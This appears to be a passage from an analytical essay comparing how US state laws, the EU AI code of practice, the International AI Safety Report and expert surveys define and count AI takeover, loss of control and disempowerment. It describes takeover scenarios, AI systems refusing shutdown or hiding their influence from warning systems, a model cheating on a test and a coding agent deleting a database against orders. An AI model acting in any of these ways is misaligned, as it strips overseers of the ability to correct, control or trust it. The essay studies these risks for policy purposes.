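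The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds and three conditions, but gives developers only 72 hours to report most incidents. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (State of New York, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*). Under the act, a fall in the value of shares is not damage to or loss of property. If AI systems gained control of every listed company and share prices collapsed, investors' losses would not count towards the billion-dollar threshold, though they might if the AI systems took the investors' shares.

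These gaps matter less than they seem to, because both laws cover risks as well as outcomes. A model that could seize a country could foreseeably kill 50 people in the process, and Greenblatt expects the average takeover to kill about half of humanity. A developer that took this seriously would have to assess the risk of takeover even if it thought a takeover without deaths was more likely. The gap is more serious for gradual disempowerment, because a developer might honestly find no risk of mass death or theft.

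### Definitions with no death count

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is closer to the second view. It is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

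A bloodless takeover would meet this definition of loss of control, one of the four specified risks in the code's Appendix 1.4, because nobody could redirect the new rulers or switch them off, however well they treated people. If AI systems bought control, that would count too once they could refuse to be shut down. A dictator's obedient AI systems would not count, because the dictator could still direct them. They might come under Appendix 1.1, which, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), covers wider risks to fundamental rights and society, including harm to democratic processes.

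However, the definition also covers minor failures. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues point out that it arguably applies to a model that cheats on a test, or to a coding system that wiped a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses an even broader definition, which includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Both definitions count a deleted database and the permanent end of human government as losses of control, so anyone using them has to judge separately how much worse the second is.

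The European code helps somewhat with this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the features the code uses to select risks, which include a large impact and being difficult or impossible to reverse. The code's reporting deadlines depend more on visible damage. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. AI rulers that kept that infrastructure running would not trigger this deadline.

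The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for governments, defines loss of control more narrowly than the code does. One or more AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. This definition excludes the deleted database but covers a lasting bloodless takeover, whether or not anyone loses property. It also excludes AI systems controlled by a human dictator, much as Greenblatt's definition of takeover does. The report mentions the "marginalisation" of humanity alongside extinction as an outcome that some experts take seriously.

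The previous edition, in 2025, required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues observed that this left it unclear whether a loss counted if people could reverse it at enormous cost. Under the new wording, such a loss counts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase but explicitly includes cases where people passively cede control. The safety report's chapter focuses on AI systems that actively undermine control and leaves over-reliance on AI mostly to a chapter on human autonomy, so a gradual sale fits the Singapore definition better.

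### Outcomes between the two tests

The legal counts and the philosophical test of lost potential measure different things, so neither is a stricter version of the other. The table compares them, and its last column is based on the assumption that nothing AI systems achieve counts towards humanity's potential.

| Outcome | California and New York laws | EU code's loss of control | 2026 safety report's loss of control | Lost potential |
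|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rogue AI agent's cyberattack kills 60 people before engineers stop it the same day | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems seize banks and data centres for good, and nobody is hurt | Yes, through lost property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems rule for good through officials, and people keep what they own | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People sell control to AI systems and can never get it back | No | Yes | Only in part | Yes |
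| AI systems rule for ten years, until people regain power in a long struggle | Only if it does enough harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| A dictator rules for good with obedient AI systems, and nobody is hurt | No | No | No | Probably |

The state laws therefore cover a one-day disaster that leaves humanity's future intact, but they can miss a permanent end to human self-government. The philosophical test covers that permanent loss but not the one-day disaster.

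Chin uses a definition of catastrophe that falls between the two. It requires either several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, so a violent takeover would count even if it killed few people. Chin treats existential risks as a subset of catastrophic ones, but AI rule through human officials is hard to fit into that scheme. Parliaments might keep meeting and borders might not change, so the disruption would be hard to see even though humanity had lost its future.

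### Grading loss of control

Loss of control covers both small failures and the end of human government, so several researchers have proposed dividing it into grades. Stix and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them detailed enough to estimate their economic cost. They rate each scenario by severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it at a cost. A "strict" loss is as severe and permanent as possible, and their example is extinction.

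They use economic cost to measure both severity and persistence. A scenario's score is

100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion),

so a disaster costing $1.4 billion, roughly where a deviation becomes a bounded loss, scores 62. The top score of 100 corresponds to a cost of about $550 trillion.

This formula works tolerably for blackouts and pandemics, but not for a takeover that leaves people comfortable. It rates severity and persistence from the same cost estimate, so the two ratings are always equal. Permanent AI rule over well-fed people would be extremely persistent but, in economic terms, hardly severe. If it made people richer, as Consensus-1 does in late 2029 in *AI 2027*, the cost would be negative and the formula would give no score. Stix and colleagues recognise part of the problem. They leave human disempowerment out of scope because it is so uncertain, and invite others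 to find better measures. They also warn that extinction, the outcome in four of their 12 scenarios, may be over-represented because its cost is easier to calculate.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) starts with a more useful distinction, between losses of control that people can recover from at extreme cost and those they can't recover from at all. He notes that the unrecoverable cases may leave humanity completely marginalised rather than extinct, so a permanent takeover without deaths belongs in this worst group. He divides the recoverable cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately undermines control, and accidental ones, which include gradual disempowerment.

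Gruetzemacher also sets out three classes of response, from closer monitoring to shutting down power grids. The highest class accepts catastrophic damage to prevent an existential outcome, and he warns that losing power could affect life support for billions. A government might then have to choose between a shutdown that would certainly kill many people and a takeover that might kill nobody. The scheme helps it choose a strong enough measure, but doesn't help it decide whether comfortable, permanent AI rule is bad enough to justify those deaths. Officials would also have to judge, during the crisis, whether waiting would make recovery impossible.

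The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0 to 5, based mostly on where signs such as deception or resistance to shutdown have appeared. At level 1, researchers see these signs only in experiments. At level 4, they are widespread in real use and cause measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed, corrective measures do not work, and the harm is large-scale. The levels could help governments prepare, but AI systems that hid their influence well would keep the warning level low, and even after a takeover, contented people might report no harm.

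A single grade will probably always describe this outcome poorly, because its severity depends on what people have lost and kept. Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative to who has it and at what level, so a family can run its own life in a country whose government has lost control of its army. An assessment of a takeover could report the number of deaths, which decisions people no longer make and how likely they are to regain them. This would be harder to write into a statute than a figure of 50, but it would show a permanent loss even when few people had died.

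### What surveys can and cannot show

The best-known survey of AI researchers puts extinction and disempowerment into one question. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results. The question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and different respondents received different versions of it.

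| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause this outcome | About 1,300 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it | About 660 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | About 660 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. The second version describes one way the first could come true, so it should not be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The 2022 edition, with 738 respondents, had the same two medians for these versions. A difference of five percentage points between groups of researchers could therefore come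 from the wording alone.

When a question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, the answer also gives only an upper limit on the probability of each. Two researchers could both answer 5% even if one gave extinction the full 5% and considered permanent disempowerment impossible, while the other gave extinction 0.1% and permanent disempowerment 4.9%. They would favour very different precautions.

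The word "similarly" causes a subtler problem. A respondent who considers a comfortable life under AI rulers far better than death might exclude that outcome because it is not similarly severe, while one who agrees with Nesov that losing the galaxies is a disaster would include it. Two researchers with identical forecasts could give different answers because their values differ. Respondents face the same choice in the survey's question about how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be. Its worst category, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", had a median of 5% and a mean of 9%.

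*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that defined AI outcomes by the number of deaths. A catastrophe meant that AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. A forecaster who was certain of a bloodless takeover could therefore have answered 0% to both questions. The median AI expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put them at about 2.1% and 0.4%. Both groups thought AI was several times more likely to cause mass death than to cause extinction.

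The tournament and both editions of the survey predate AI agents that can work for days, so they are less reliable as evidence of what experts think now.

### Christiano's separate answers

In 2023 Christiano gave separate estimates for three outcomes that people often confuse. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that more than half of people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years at 46%. He counted AI as powerful if it could make human labour obsolete.

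The three figures overlap, so they cannot be added. Christiano attributed 11 of the 20 percentage points for mass death to takeover and the other 9 to different causes. Another 15 points of the 46 came from ways of ruining the future that involve neither takeover nor mass death, such as a permanent dystopia. Separating the overlaps gives five outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| A takeover, and most people die | 11% |
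| A takeover, and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die | 9% |
| No takeover and no mass death, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Half of the takeovers in this forecast therefore leave most people alive, similar to the average in Greenblatt's later estimate. A takeover could also kill people after the first ten years, but Christiano put nearly all of his takeover probability within that period, so the correction is probably small.

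Based on the table, he might have answered the AI Impacts question with 20% if he counted only outcomes with mass death, 31% if he counted every takeover as disempowerment, or 46% if he counted every irreversibly damaged future as disempowerment.

Christiano said readers should treat his figures as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything new. Of the 22% for takeover, 15 points were for systems that humans build and 7 for their smarter successors. Only the 15% was related to his work. The estimate assumed that people would try to prevent a takeover. If nobody did, he would have raised the 15% to about 50%.

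Later forecasts are harder to compare with Christiano's. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has given a p(doom) of about 12% and a chance of at least 9% that humanity is extinct by 2050. Extinction therefore accounts for at least three-quarters of his p(doom). For Christiano, the share can hardly be above 20/46, or 43%, and is probably lower, because most people can die without humanity going extinct. The two may disagree about how often people would survive a takeover, or Buterin may not count survival under AI rule as doom, and the numbers alone don't show which.

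A clearer forecast, from the LessWrong debate over Nesov's 2025 example, puts extinction at 10% to 30% and extinction or permanent disempowerment at 90% to 95%. The extinction figure is close to Christiano's estimate for deaths, but the combined figure is about twice his broadest estimate, so nearly all of the disagreement is about futures in which people live.

Levin's reply to Greenblatt also defines its outcomes exactly, but only by the share of people killed. Its 63% estimate for futures with few or no deaths therefore includes worlds where people govern themselves as well as worlds where they have permanently lost self-government.
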